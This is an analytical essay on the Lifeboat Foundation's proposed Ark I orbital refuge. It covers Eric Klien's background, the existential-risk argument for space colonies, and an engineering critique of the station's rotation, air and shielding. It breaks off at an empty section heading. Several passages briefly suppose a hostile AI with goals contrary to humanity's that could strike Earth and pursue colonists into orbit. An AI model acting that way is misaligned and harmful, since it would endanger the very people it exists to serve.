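# The Lifeboat Foundation's Ark I and its plans for human survival in space

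## What is the Lifeboat Foundation, and where did its space ark come from?

The Lifeboat Foundation is a small American nonprofit concerned with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Eric Klien, an internet entrepreneur, founded it in 2002 and still runs it as president. Its best-known proposal is Ark I, a rotating space station that exists only as a design. It would orbit Earth with 1,000 permanent residents and room for 500 visitors. Ark I was meant to be self-sustaining, keeping its people alive and its equipment working indefinitely without supplies from Earth. If a catastrophe made the planet uninhabitable, the people on board would carry on the species and eventually resettle Earth.

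Ark I combines two ideas with separate histories, the space habitat and the refuge. A space habitat is a structure in space where people live permanently, unlike the International Space Station, whose crews go home after some months. A refuge is a place kept so that some people survive a catastrophe that kills the rest. The essay Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) describes a few thousand people in a hardened, self-sufficient colony, preserving existing knowledge and technology until they are numerous enough to restart civilisation. A refuge need not be in space, since a bunker would count, and most proposals for space habitats have had nothing to do with catastrophe.

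### A website, its programs and its advisers

The Lifeboat Foundation, which proposed Ark I, is a small organisation based in Gardnerville, Nevada. In January 2026, however, its home page advertised for a headquarters supervisor who would train with the president near Austin, Texas, and whose duties would range from financial paperwork to cleaning. The directors live in different parts of the world, and Klien said in a Vice interview, *Why Not Build Your Own Island Country?*, that they had held their meetings over Skype for free.

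The foundation mostly produces what it calls programs. A program is usually a long web document about one danger or means of survival, written by advisory board members, with an invitation for readers to send suggestions. Current programs include AIShield, AsteroidShield, BioShield, NanoShield, LifeShield Bunkers and Space Habitats. Ark I is part of Space Habitats. The NanoShield document has a software-style version number, 0.90.2.13.

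The advisory boards had 221 members in October 2006, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* from late that year, including philosophers, biologists, lawyers, space experts and three Nobel laureates. They now have more than 3,000, according to the foundation's current biography of its president, *Eric Klien*, including five Nobel laureates, two of whom are listed on a memorial board. When the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer announced his appointment in a blog post, *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006), he emphasized his fellow members, who included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the novelists David Brin and Gregory Benford, and two Nobel laureates. Because 3,000 people can hardly review a station design together, the boards' size is better evidence of how many people would lend the cause their names than of how much engineering anyone did for it.

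### Klien's earlier plan: a country at sea

Klien had tried to found a new community once before. From 1986 to 1991 he worked for a company that made stock-analysis software, and he made enough in the market to retire to Las Vegas. In 1992 he worked hard on the campaign of Tamara Clark, a Libertarian candidate for the Nevada state senate. (Libertarians want as little government and as much individual freedom as possible.) He became convinced that there had been election fraud, and told Vice that he had concluded "I may as well start my own country."

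The result was the Atlantis Project, which he launched in 1993. With the architect Jim Albea, he planned Oceania, an independent floating city in the Caribbean. Klien (1994), in *Oceania WWW site announcement*, offered visitors the new country's constitution and laws, colour pictures and animations of the city, and instructions for getting a passport. Wayne Gramlich, a software engineer who later co-founded the Seasteading Institute to promote permanent settlements on the ocean, thought the technology should have come first. "You don't even have the technology and you have a constitution?" he recalled thinking, in an interview with Baxter (2025), in *Seasteading is making a comeback*. But the pictures helped inspire his own work, according to io9's *Ephemerisle Is Waterworld With a More Realistic Budget*.

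Some activity on Oceania continued after April 1994, when its website, as quoted by io9, says the project ended for "lack of interest". The project's newsletter, the Oceania Oracle (1994), was still coming out in November, and Klien's announcement of the website, with its "new country in development", circulated in December. But the project did not recover. Hakai Magazine's *The Quest for a Floating Utopia* tells what is evidently the same story without naming Klien: a handful of magazines covered the plan, but its author could not find enough potential citizens to pay for construction. Klien gave Vice a similar explanation, adding that before the web it cost a great deal to reach interested people at all.

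Oceania is linked to the ark in two ways. First, the newsletter lists the Atlantis Project itself as a supplier of *The Millennial Project*, Marshall Savage's 1992 book, which lays out a path from floating cities at sea to colonies in orbit and eventually across the galaxy. Klien was therefore promoting a book on space colonisation eight years before he had a foundation to pursue it. Second, Klien had a ship in mind for the name "Lifeboat" before he used it for a spaceship. He told Vice that he bought the address lifeboat.com because he was thinking of one day running a hospital ship that would offer medical treatments American regulators had not yet approved.

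The motive changed. Both the current biography and an older one, Lifeboat Foundation's *Eric Klien*, trace the foundation to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002, Klien feared that terrorists would soon have weapons able to kill everyone, and a floating city in the Caribbean would not protect people from those.

The social plan changed less. Oceania was to be a small, voluntary community with its own rules. In the first long interview about the arks, Space N Stuff's *The Lifeboat Foundation* (2002), Klien said that each colony would be free to set its own laws and standards of conduct, and that every passenger would be intensively screened. The resemblance is even clearer in *Ark I*, by Dickey, Doehring and Globus, which opens by complaining about the loss of privacy on a crowded, heavily armed planet and suggests living instead on a small spaceship with a couple of thousand people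 who trust one another. It later calls a space settlement "the ultimate gated community", where an airlock makes immigration easy to control.

The comparison has limits. Klien did not make it in his 2002 and 2003 interviews, and the gated-community passage may well be the work of Al Globus, a long-standing advocate of space settlement who had his own reasons for liking the idea. The arks were also meant to be rather less exclusive than Oceania, which depended on citizens who would put up the money. Some ark passengers would pay, but others would win their places through a lottery or scholarships.

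### The space habitat before Ark I

Globus's name on the page suggests that the engineering came from 1970s work on space settlements. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, argued in that decade that people should settle in large rotating structures in open space instead of on the Moon or Mars. Rotation would replace gravity, because someone standing on the inside of the rim of a spinning wheel feels an outward push, and at the right size and speed that push matches their weight on Earth. In the summer of 1975, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Stanford University produced a complete design for the Stanford torus, a ring-shaped tube nearly 1.8 kilometres across that would house 10,000 people and turn about once a minute. O'Neill published his book *The High Frontier* in 1976 and founded the Space Studies Institute in 1977 to pursue the idea.

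The other half of his scheme concerned materials. *SSI 50*, an event notice from his Space Studies Institute, summarizes his view that development on this scale will never be economical while the structural mass has to be launched from Earth. It would have to come from the Moon or the asteroids, where gravity is weaker.

Ark I adopts both ideas, with rotating wheels and bulk materials that Dickey and colleagues want to take from the Moon and near-Earth asteroids. To explain artificial gravity, they use the example of a colony with a radius of 895 metres that turns once a minute, the same radius and rotation rate as the Stanford torus. Ark I would be far smaller, with a tenth of the torus's population.

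O'Neill's reasons, however, were mostly different from Klien's. O'Neill wanted room, clean energy and relief for an overburdened planet, but by 2001 even his admirers could see that these goals had not moved the public. In *An Alliance to Rescue Civilization*, a banquet speech to O'Neill's own institute, Burrows (2001) reviewed experts' failed predictions of Mars landings and Moon colonies by 1984. He concluded that most people would go on ignoring migration to space unless they had a far more compelling reason than exploration, and he proposed survival. He remarked that not everyone in the port of Palos turned out to cheer Columbus in 1492, but that some would have felt differently had they known the town was about to be destroyed. A year later, Klien set up an organisation on the same premise.

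### From arks first to arks last

In 2002 the foundation's whole purpose was to develop arks. The interviewer for Space N Stuff, a website for space enthusiasts, described its work as research towards building "Arks" that would house permanent residents away from Earth, one colony at a time, with the first in orbit around 2020. Klien accepted the description and said that work on the Ark I design had reached its fourth phase, "technical credibility". *Group makes plans to explore life-like Earth on other planets*, an article from the period in the student newspaper The Oracle, also presents leaving Earth as his ultimate goal, but it repeats several of his answers from the August interview word for word and so adds little independent evidence.

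Space N Stuff's follow-up, *Interview with Eric Klien, Part II* (2003), has the same summary but now describes the arks as an insurance policy against extinction. In an early sign of a different approach, Klien was also encouraging the public to lend spare computer time to a search for smallpox drugs, which is a way to stop a catastrophe on Earth rather than escape one.

Three years later, the foundation's priorities had reversed. The mission statement Sawyer copied in March 2006 begins with the safe adoption of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. It then lists giving up some dangerous technologies where feasible, and developing defences against viruses and hostile nanomachines. Self-sustaining space colonies come last, "in case the other defensive strategies fail". That August, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006), the foundation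 launched four programs: BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats. It announced 11 more, including an AntimatterShield. According to the late-2006 Wikipedia article, "shields" were meant to neutralise a danger, and "preservers" to help people survive one that got through.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* proposes specific defences against most dangers, such as a $100 billion program against engineered viruses and a network of sensors that would detect and stop harmful nanotechnology, somewhat as an immune system deals with infection. Space colonies and sealed bunkers are backups in case these defences fail. The foundation offers no shield against antimatter bombs or certain accidents at particle accelerators, which might destroy the planet outright, and proposes only colonies away from Earth.

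The foundation seems never to have announced the change, so its cause has to be inferred. It came between February 2003 and March 2006. In October 2005 Klien sold his web-hosting company to work on Lifeboat full-time, and the board he was assembling had many more people who could contribute on viruses, nanotechnology and AI than on orbital construction. The awards reflected the same interests. Lifeboat Foundation's *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology* (2006) names as recipients Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, and Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had warned that new technologies might make humanity extinct. Klien's own priorities may not have moved as far as the mission statement did. In a 2007 essay he was still calling for colonies and described the foundation's pro-science wording as a wrapper for its real aims.

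### The Alliance to Rescue Civilization

While the arks were moving down the list, Lifeboat took in the Alliance to Rescue Civilization (ARC), another group with a plan for surviving off Earth. ARC grew out of a 1999 essay in the magazine *Ad Astra* by William Burrows and Robert Shapiro, which argued that humanity should keep a copy of itself somewhere besides Earth. Burrows, the speaker at the 2001 banquet, was a historian of spaceflight who taught journalism at New York University, and Shapiro was a biochemist there. Ray Erikson, who ran an aerospace company, and Steven Wolfe, a former congressional aide who had helped pass the Space Settlement Act of 1988, joined them later.

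In the summer of 2006, Caesar interviewed Burrows for the *Independent* article *In the event of an emergency...store blueprints on the moon*. The first part of the plan was a computer archive in a secure base on the Moon, holding DNA and historical, cultural and scientific records in a permanently readable format. Burrows preferred the Moon because it is only about four days away. His second choice was a large space station, and he ruled out starting on Mars. The second part of the plan, which he said occurred to him after the first discussions, was to put a small human population on the Moon too. He quoted Shapiro's justification: "no skipper goes to sea without a lifeboat."

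It is unclear how many people would live at the base or for how long, and the two founders may never have decided. Their biographies on Lifeboat's site, *William E. Burrows, M.A* and *Dr. Robert Shapiro*, mention a "man-tended base", which in space engineering normally means one that crews visit from time to time. They also quote a *New York Times* article that describes a staff ready to restart the human race with frozen eggs and sperm. A later paper, *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, describes the goal as a constantly inhabited refuge.

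Lifeboat absorbed ARC sometime between the summer of 2006 and early February 2007. Reference works usually give the year as 2007, but it may well have been late 2006. Burrows was still speaking for an independent group that summer, when he and his colleagues hoped to raise seed money at an autumn conference. By February 2, 2007, *Darwin and Luna* (2007), a post on the space exploration blog Centauri Dreams, described ARC as "now a part of the Lifeboat Foundation".

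The two groups suited each other, but an archive and a colony guard against different losses. An archive preserves knowledge. It can be small and unattended for long stretches, and supply ships can maintain it for as long as Earth can send them. It is most useful after a disaster that wrecks civilisation but leaves survivors on Earth who can read it. If nobody on Earth survives, the records are worthless unless the base's staff can found a new population. The base would then have to grow food, raise children and replace worn-out machinery without help from Earth, as a colony must. ARC could start with an archive and add people later, but Ark I had to be able to sustain a colony as soon as help from Earth stopped.

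## Why did the foundation want people living off Earth, and does the argument hold?

The Lifeboat Foundation argues that killing large numbers of people is becoming easier. In its FAQ, it predicts that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will soon let a small group, or even one person, dominate or destroy the world. It says a nanotechnology attack would need only about the same resources as the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI believed were the work of one man. Defences may stop most such attacks, but nobody can count on them to stop every one, so the foundation concludes that some people should live where the disaster cannot reach them.

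The point about defences is easy to accept because the foundation admits how its own could fail. The owners of its proposed nanotechnology sensor network might use it to oppress everyone else, and a software bug or a hacker could make the network destructive. Arms control would need strict, enforceable agreements among all governments, which the foundation doubts would be easy to get. It notes that the US government had posted the "recipe" for the 1918 influenza virus on the internet.

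The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) gives the insurance argument a stricter form in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* A catastrophe can end the species only if it strikes every separate pocket of humanity. It is far less likely to strike them all if the pockets are independent, meaning that a catastrophe in one does not necessarily cause a catastrophe in another. Space colonies would make the pockets independent and so make extinction far less likely. The argument depends almost entirely on whether colonies would in fact be independent.

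A disaster can also kill millions of people without threatening the species. The foundation warns that a germ from a small lab could kill "tens of millions of people or more", and it puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 20 to 50 million. That pandemic left about 97% of humanity alive. Humanity would survive a disaster of that size without an ark, because billions of people would still be alive on Earth.

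### Which disasters call for a colony?

For most of the dangers in its FAQ, including engineered germs, the foundation recommends only defences. It supports telescopes to find asteroids and a plan to nudge one off course, and it supports dismantling old Soviet nuclear weapons. It recommends space colonies in only two answers, on nanotechnology and on physics disasters, although the nanotechnology answer also mentions "other" catastrophes that might make Earth uninhabitable.

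The foundation's nanotechnology argument was about molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom, which it thought might arrive by 2020. It feared an arms race ending in war, and grey goo, self-copying machines that consume the living world. It accepted that newer designs by Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book raised the problem, made an accident unlikely. Its main worry was that someone would release goo on purpose, perhaps a hobbyist with no motive, since people had already written thousands of useless and destructive computer viruses. Molecular manufacturing had not arrived by 2020, which counts against the forecast but does not show that such machines are impossible.

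The physics disasters are antimatter bombs and accidents at particle accelerators. A collision might create a small black hole, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself. This worry continued after the FAQ in a 2019 post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, *Why it is dangerous to build ever larger big bang machines*, which attacked plans for a successor to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Physicists usually reply that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying either. Antimatter bombs seem even less likely, since laboratories have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter. Colonies are therefore the only remedy the foundation offers for the dangers on its list that seem least likely to arise.

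The foundation thought artificial intelligence could become dangerous as early as 2035. To guard against this, it recommends "Friendly AI", a proposal by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit, for machines whose goals would be safe for people. The foundation does not explain why it leaves out colonies here, but one good reason is that a hostile machine intelligence, unlike a virus, might pursue people into orbit. Gottlieb, following the philosopher Toby Ord, treats AI with goals contrary to ours as a plausible exception to independence, because if it struck Earth it would probably strike every colony as well.

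### Klien's "Religion of Science"

Klien gave a more personal version of the argument in his essay *Religion of Science*, which the blogger Pamela Geller published on her site Atlas Shrugs on August 13, 2007. He called science a religion and said accelerating technology would soon make it capable of mass human sacrifice. He wrote that no extraterrestrial civilisation had survived this religion so far, and he wanted colonies "in space and elsewhere" so that "at least SOME people" on Earth would survive.

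His evidence was the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Its premise is that each of us is like a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If humanity lasted for millions of years in enormous numbers, people alive now would be among the very first, which would be improbable, so a shorter future is more likely than it seemed.

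Klien concluded that Earth must have the most technologically advanced civilisation that humanity can know about. He presumably reasoned that long-lived, advanced civilisations would contain most of the minds in the universe, so if any existed, we should expect to find ourselves in one. Even if that is right, it does not show that other civilisations killed themselves, because they may never have arisen or may have stayed on their home planets. According to Centauri Dreams, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used similar reasoning to argue that a significant fraction of extraterrestrials must be on their home planets. He based this on the fact that humans have been around for 200,000 years in a universe 13.7 billion years old and are still on one small planet.

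The doomsday argument is also a problem for anyone who hopes an ark will lead to a great human future, because it implies that all such futures are less likely. It is only a weak objection to the ark alone, since a constant population of a thousand people living 80 years each would add only about 12.5 million lives over a million years, compared with roughly 100 billion humans born so far. The argument would be a strong objection to expecting their descendants to resettle Earth in the billions.

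The essay is better known for a passage on fundraising. Klien wrote that he had built the foundation with "a Trojan Horse meme", wrapping its goals in the language of the religion he was attacking. His example was the mission statement's opening words about "encouraging scientific advancements". In 2011 a commenter in an online discussion doubted that Klien had written this, having found a version of the essay on Geller's blog that didn't mention a Trojan horse. But quotations of the passage trace to a copy of her site archived in January 2008, five months after publication and about three years before the dispute. Geller could have altered the text in those five months. But the mission statement does open with the words the essay gives, and the purpose of an ark is to save "at least SOME people", so Klien probably wrote the passage.

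### Six million times the security

An obvious objection is that colonists would take dangerous people with them. The Lifeboat Foundation answers that a small place is easier to police, and points out that Israel can secure an aeroplane but cannot stop every attack on civilians across the country. It claims that Earth would need security six million times as strict as a colony's to have the same chance of survival.

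The figure of six million comes from dividing six billion people, roughly the world population when the foundation began, by the 1,000 residents of a colony. Suppose every person has the same small yearly chance, p, of destroying the place where they live. A place with N people then faces a yearly risk of about p × N, as long as the result is small. Earth has six million times as many people as the colony, so the two risks match only if each person on Earth is six million times less likely to destroy Earth than each colonist is to destroy the colony.

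The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one person is as likely to destroy a planet as a space station. Destroying a planet would take a weapon that does not yet exist, while a fire, a hole in the hull or poisoned air might be enough to destroy a station. The aeroplane is a poor example for the same reason. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Airport screening did nothing to stop him, because the airline trusted him.

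Suppose each of a colony's 1,000 residents has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of wrecking it. The colony's yearly risk is then about 1%, and its risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Earth, with six billion people, would face the same risk if each person's yearly chance of destroying it were 1 in 600 billion. If the true chance is lower, Earth is safer than the colony.

The insurance argument can still hold, because a backup does not have to be safer than the original. Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% over five centuries, though the foundation quotes the figure without the time span. Spread evenly, that is about 7% per century. If a colony with a 63% risk fails independently of Earth, the chance of losing both within the century is 0.07 × 0.63, or a little over 4%. With ten such colonies, all independent of one another, the chance of losing every colony is 0.63^10,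 or about 1%, and the chance of losing Earth as well is about 0.07%.

But if nobody replaced the colonies that failed, the chance that all ten were gone would rise from 1% after one century to 23% after two and 60% after three. Survivors would need to build new colonies as well as maintain their own, which is a lot to ask of 1,000 people.

### When colonies fail together

The benefit also shrinks quickly if the colonies share Earth's risks. If half of Earth's 7% risk comes from disasters that would also reach the colonies, at least 3.5% remains, whether there are ten colonies or a thousand. Gottlieb follows Ord in the sensible view that colonies remove only the risk from disasters that would not strike every settlement together.

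Colonies could fail together because they would be tied to one another or to Earth. Colonies built to the same design would have the same flaws, and those that depended on Earth for spare parts would all start to fail when deliveries stopped. War could also spread between colonies, as could a disease or a self-copying machine that travels with passengers or cargo.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Supplemental FAQ* acknowledges that someone might carry a replicator aboard. It argues that grey goo could not escape Earth's gravity on its own, so guards would mainly have to search the passengers, which would be easier than searching a biosphere but not necessarily easy. It also admits that a meteor strike could in theory blast goo into space, and says that colonies should be as far from Earth as possible. That advice is hard to reconcile with Ark I's planned starting orbit, which is only 400 kilometres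 up.

The foundation uses "lifeboat" to mean a colony that people would already be living in when disaster struck, unlike a ship's lifeboat, which people board after the accident. One reason it gives for launching the colonies as early as possible is that goo would be difficult to search for. Spacecraft that evacuated people during the emergency would be much weaker insurance, since the danger might already be among the passengers and there would be little time to look for it. They would also save very few people. With 1,000 places for six billion people, a fair lottery would give each person a 1 in 6 million chance, the same ratio as in the security claim, so almost everyone alive would have more to gain from defences that worked.

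### Scott Aaronson's refusal

In October 2005 Klien invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join the scientific advisory board. Aaronson declined in a blog post, *Missing the boat* (2005). He distrusted predictions about specific technologies, especially ones a science-fiction writer would come up with, and thought the risk of grey goo was small. He considered climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation more pressing. He also doubted that anyone could tell which precautions against such unlikely events would help. He suggested that an ark might alert hostile aliens to our existence, and that grey goo, which humanity had outlawed for its own protection, might be the only weapon against their warships.

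One commenter replied that an ark would presumably also protect against the dangers Aaronson wanted to put first. The commenter added that if the goal is to maximise the number of humans who ever live, the chance of settling other planets outweighs almost everything else. The reply holds for a nuclear war or climate disaster that kills everyone on Earth, but an ark does not help with the far more likely ones that kill or impoverish only some people. Those are reason enough to put nuclear war and climate change first.

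Aaronson answered that the ark itself was improbable. He cited the failure of Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, and the lack of interest in settling Antarctica permanently, which would be much easier than settling space. He said he could not compare the chance of a working ark with the chance that its antimatter engine would blow up the Earth at launch.

The aliens were a joke, but the general worry is serious. Gottlieb discusses the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that expansion into space would itself create existential risks. People who can steer asteroids away from Earth can also steer them towards it, and colonies too distant to share a government might become enemies. Gottlieb replies that settlements across the solar system could also intercept more natural asteroids, and sooner, so the net effect is unclear. This uncertainty does not refute the case for an ark,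 but nobody can assume that an ark would lower the total risk, and Aaronson was right to demand more than a frightening scenario.

Another commenter argued that with stakes so high, a rational person ought to think about superhuman AI even if the chance of influencing it is tiny, and recommended Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to make it safe. That is a good case for research but a poor one for a spaceship because, as a third commenter explained, robots pursuing the fugitives would easily catch them.

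### Would a bunker do?

A refuge on Earth could provide much of the same insurance. The Lifeboat Foundation rejects islands because the coming dangers "will leave no place of sanctuary on Earth's surface!" It rejects deep-sea colonies because of the water pressure, and because the sea is part of the biosphere that grey goo could consume. Yet it also supports self-contained bunkers, which it says would use much of the same technology as space colonies. These positions are consistent only if the bunkers are meant for lesser disasters, because goo that could consume the ocean could probably get into a bunker too.

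Ian Stoner, a philosopher who opposes settling Mars, thinks colonies protect against very little. He argues that people would carry war and environmental destruction with them, and that humans could have survived even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which died, in his view, "because they lacked blankets". Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars. He adds that the fair alternative to a space program is a massive series of bunkers stocked for thousands of years, which makes the choice harder than Stoner suggests. He also cites Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who has questioned how much refuges would help.

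A refuge matters to the survival of the species only if a disaster kills everyone outside it and spares the people inside. Moving the refuge into space would let its occupants survive more severe disasters, but it wouldn't improve the species' chances in disasters that leave plenty of survivors elsewhere.

Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, make the most direct comparison between space colonies and shelters on Earth. They began on opposite sides but jointly concluded that shelters could survive anything a colony could, except grey goo or a rogue AI. If Ord is right that a rogue AI would also reach the colonies, grey goo is the only exception.

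Shelters on Earth are also cheaper in their estimates, though the numbers are rough. They scale down Elon Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a Martian city of a million people, and get $1.6 billion to $160 billion for 16,000 people, or $400,000 to $40 million per family of four, for transport alone. For a shelter they suggest about $250,000 per family. That figure divides the $1 billion cost of the world's largest office building among 4,000 families, and leaves out the machinery to supply food and energy. A shelter built to withstand the worst disasters would need nearly everything a colony needs except the rocket. But its builders could test it with help nearby, and evacuate everyone if the air went bad.

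Nick D and Rob S therefore recommend building on Earth first. They did find one political advantage for space. A government that lost interest could easily close a shelter on Earth, but bringing thousands of colonists home would cost billions and take years, so a colony might outlast the enthusiasm for it. But if the government could neither bring the colonists home nor afford to supply them, they would be in serious trouble unless they could already support themselves.

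Gottlieb answers the cost objection by pointing to falling launch prices and to money that people would spend on space for other reasons, such as inspiration or profit. He adds that the insurance argument doesn't require anyone to start now. He prefers Mars, which has water and a thin atmosphere. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* he also considers a large space station between the Earth and the Moon, but writes that it would have far less room than Mars and would arguably need continual resources from Earth, "which would defeat the purpose." The same objection applies to Ark I, unless its 1,000 residents could make or repair everything they needed to stay alive.

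## What was Ark I supposed to be, and could it work?

Ark I's 1,000 residents would live in four rotating wheels joined by a central bridge. In Dickey and colleagues' design, each wheel has a radius of 150 metres and houses 250 people. Visitors would mostly stay in the bridge, which would have no artificial gravity and would contain a third of the living quarters. Power would come from solar panels and four fission reactors, one in the hub of each wheel. People would travel to and from Earth in shuttles called WaveRiders, each seating 72 passengers.

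The wheels would consist largely of mass-produced parts. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ark I Design/Construction*, a standard room is 7.5 metres square, about the size of a large studio apartment. Builders would assemble the rooms from rounded corner and edge pieces and flat, foam-cored panels, then stack them on nine floors. Residents could seal any room, so an apartment could act as a "temporary lifeboat" if the hull failed. The lifeboat idea seems sound, because one person in a sealed room with a three-metre ceiling could last several days before exhaled carbon dioxide became dangerous.

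The flat panels are more doubtful. Even at the low air pressure planned for Ark I, the air would press on every square metre with the weight of about 3.4 tonnes. If the room above lost its air, the load on a ceiling would be about 190 tonnes. Engineers usually make pressure vessels round because flat walls bend under such loads, and the foundation gives no calculation of the panels' strength. Some other safety features are not very practical. For example, a layer of ferrofluid, a magnetic liquid, would cover the windows and flow into any hole, but ferrofluids are usually black and would block the view.

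### The designer, the text and the passengers

Michael Dickey developed most of Ark I's design and made all the 3D artwork while working full time at a pharmaceutical company and running a small business, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Dickey*. A three-minute video of the station and its shuttles reminded the blogger flyingsinger (2008) of the spaceliner docking in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

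Al Globus's visible contribution to Ark I is text on its page. The long list of reasons for living in orbit matches his essay *Space Settlement Basics*, from the National Space Society, almost word for word, including the example of children who need strong bones for a trip to Disneyland. Globus uses his own weight, 73 kilograms, to show how heavy someone from Mars would feel on Earth, and the Ark I page changes this to "a person who weighs 73kg". The same material appears in a book that Globus was drafting around 2003, which also suggests sending quarrelling colonies to opposite sides of the Sun. That makes it more likely that he wrote the "gated community" passage too.

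The list is a general case for orbital colonies, so it is not evidence that Globus checked Dickey's design. Its claim of round-the-clock sunlight is wrong for Ark I, because a station 400 kilometres up would normally spend more than a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Globus's essay now allows for about 45 minutes of night in every 90, but the Ark I page still has the old claim.

In interviews with Space N Stuff, Klien said that lottery tickets would cost "a dollar or so" and that a winner could bring three companions. Illness would exclude only people who could not survive the journey or had a highly contagious disease. A convicted murderer would have little chance of passing the security screening, though a prisoner on death row could give a winning ticket to someone else. Klien also wanted psychological tests for anyone on board with access to dangerous technology.

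He never mentioned choosing people for their skills. If the lottery filled the whole station with groups of four, 250 winners and their companions would have to run four nuclear reactors, perform surgery and grow all the food. Some could learn these skills, but a colony that might lose contact with Earth would need many of them from the first day.

### Spin and air

Dickey's figures for artificial gravity are correct. The acceleration at the rim is ω²r, where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and r is the radius. At 2.4427 revolutions per minute, ω is 0.2558, so a wheel with a radius of 150 metres gives 9.8 metres per second squared, or 1 g, which is Earth's gravity. The innermost rooms are supposed to have 0.7 g, which puts them 105 metres from the centre. That leaves 45 metres for the nine floors, or five metres each.

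Dickey and colleagues overstate the case when they call the disorienting effects of rotation "unnoticeable" at this size. Someone walking around the rim at 1.5 metres per second would feel about 8% heavier in one direction and 8% lighter in the other, though people could probably get used to it. In *Kalpana One Space Settlement* (2006), Globus, Arora and colleagues limited their design to two revolutions per minute but admitted that the limit had little support. Globus later concluded from a literature review that settlers could tolerate four revolutions per minute after at most a day or so of adjustment (Globus, Covey and Faber, *Space Settlement*, 2017).

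The 0.7 g rooms may also be acceptable. Space Settlement Progress' *Homing in on the Gravity Prescription* discusses research suggesting that at least 0.67 g is better for muscles on long missions, although nobody knows how much gravity a pregnancy or a growing child needs.

The bridge is a bigger problem. Dickey and colleagues write that people have "no problem" living without weight for up to a year. But Doehring, in *Space Habitats*, another of the foundation's program documents, explains that weightlessness wastes muscle and thins bone, and that astronauts exercise for an hour or more a day to limit the damage. If a catastrophe struck while the station was full, 500 visitors would be stranded in quarters unfit for permanent living and would have to move into the wheels.

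It is also unclear how the bridge would stay weightless. If it turned with the wheels, a person ten metres from its centre would feel about 7% of normal weight. If it stayed still, it would need large, airtight rotating joints for people to pass through. Locking everything together could also make Ark I tumble end over end, as a long object spinning about its long axis gradually does. Globus, Arora and colleagues shortened Kalpana One for this reason. Four wheels on a common axle would be safe only if they were close together.

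Ark I's air would be 60% oxygen at a third of normal pressure, which provides about 96% as much oxygen per breath as air at sea level. Crews on Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, breathed a similar mixture for up to 84 days. The low pressure would reduce the load on the hull.

Dickey and colleagues say that the nitrogen will suppress fires, but this is true only in comparison with pure oxygen. Ordinary air has nearly four molecules of nitrogen for each molecule of oxygen, and the nitrogen absorbs much of a flame's heat. Ark I would have only two molecules of nitrogen for every three of oxygen, so many materials would catch fire more easily and burn faster than they do on Earth, and nobody could escape a fire by going outside.

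### Four million tonnes of shielding

The foundation offers two defences against radiation. One is a powerful magnetic field around the station, though nobody has generated such a field on anything like this scale. The other is ten tonnes of lunar or asteroid material on every square metre of hull.

The foundation does not give the wheels' width. If they are 20 metres wide, each 45-metre-deep wheel has about 104,000 square metres of hull and needs just over a million tonnes of shielding. Four wheels need about 4.2 million tonnes, roughly 10,000 times the mass of the International Space Station. The world's rockets put at most a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year, so they would need something like a thousand years to launch the shielding. Even at $140 a kilogram, a target price that Globus, Covey and Faber quote for a future SpaceX rocket, the launches would cost nearly $600 billion,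 equal to about 70 of Klien's dollar lottery tickets for every person alive.

Using material from space would avoid those launches, but someone would have to build mines and a system to transport millions of tonnes of rock before the first residents could move in.

Kalpana One, Globus's own design, has the same difficulty but uses its shielding more efficiently. It is a cylinder, 250 metres in radius and 325 metres long, that would house 3,000 people. Globus, Arora and colleagues chose a cylinder because it has less hull to shield than a ring with the same living space at full gravity. They estimate a total mass of about seven million tonnes, or 2,300 tonnes per resident. Ark I would need about 4,200 tonnes per resident for shielding alone.

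Ten years later Globus found a way to avoid nearly all of this. Globus and Strout (2016), in *Orbital Space Settlement Radiation Shielding*, used NASA software to calculate doses in different orbits. They set limits of 20 millisieverts a year for most people and 6.6 milligrays a year for pregnant women. The first is the recommended limit for radiation workers and about six times the average natural background in the United States. In an orbit 500 kilometres above the equator, the Earth and its magnetic field provide so much protection that a hull equivalent to 10 kilograms of plastic per square metre meets both limits.

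The result depends on staying over the equator. Globus and Strout calculate that at 600 kilometres, with a tonne of water shielding per square metre, the dose would be 13 millisieverts a year over the equator but 79 in an orbit tilted by 45 degrees, because tilted orbits pass through a zone of intense radiation over the South Atlantic. They call their conclusions preliminary because there is hardly any data on how a lifetime of low-level cosmic rays affects people.

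This is the most hopeful finding for anything like Ark I. Globus, Covey and Faber estimate that an unshielded station would need only 16 to 19 tonnes per resident, with 40 square metres of living space each. A station for 1,500 people would therefore have a mass of under 30,000 tonnes. Ark I would be heavier because its wheels are so roomy, but builders could launch a smaller version from Earth. The foundation reported the result in a blog post, *Towards an Economically Viable roadmap to large scale space colonization*, but the Ark I page still calls for shielding by magnetic fields or ten tonnes of material per square metre, and does not specify an equatorial orbit.

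### Getting there

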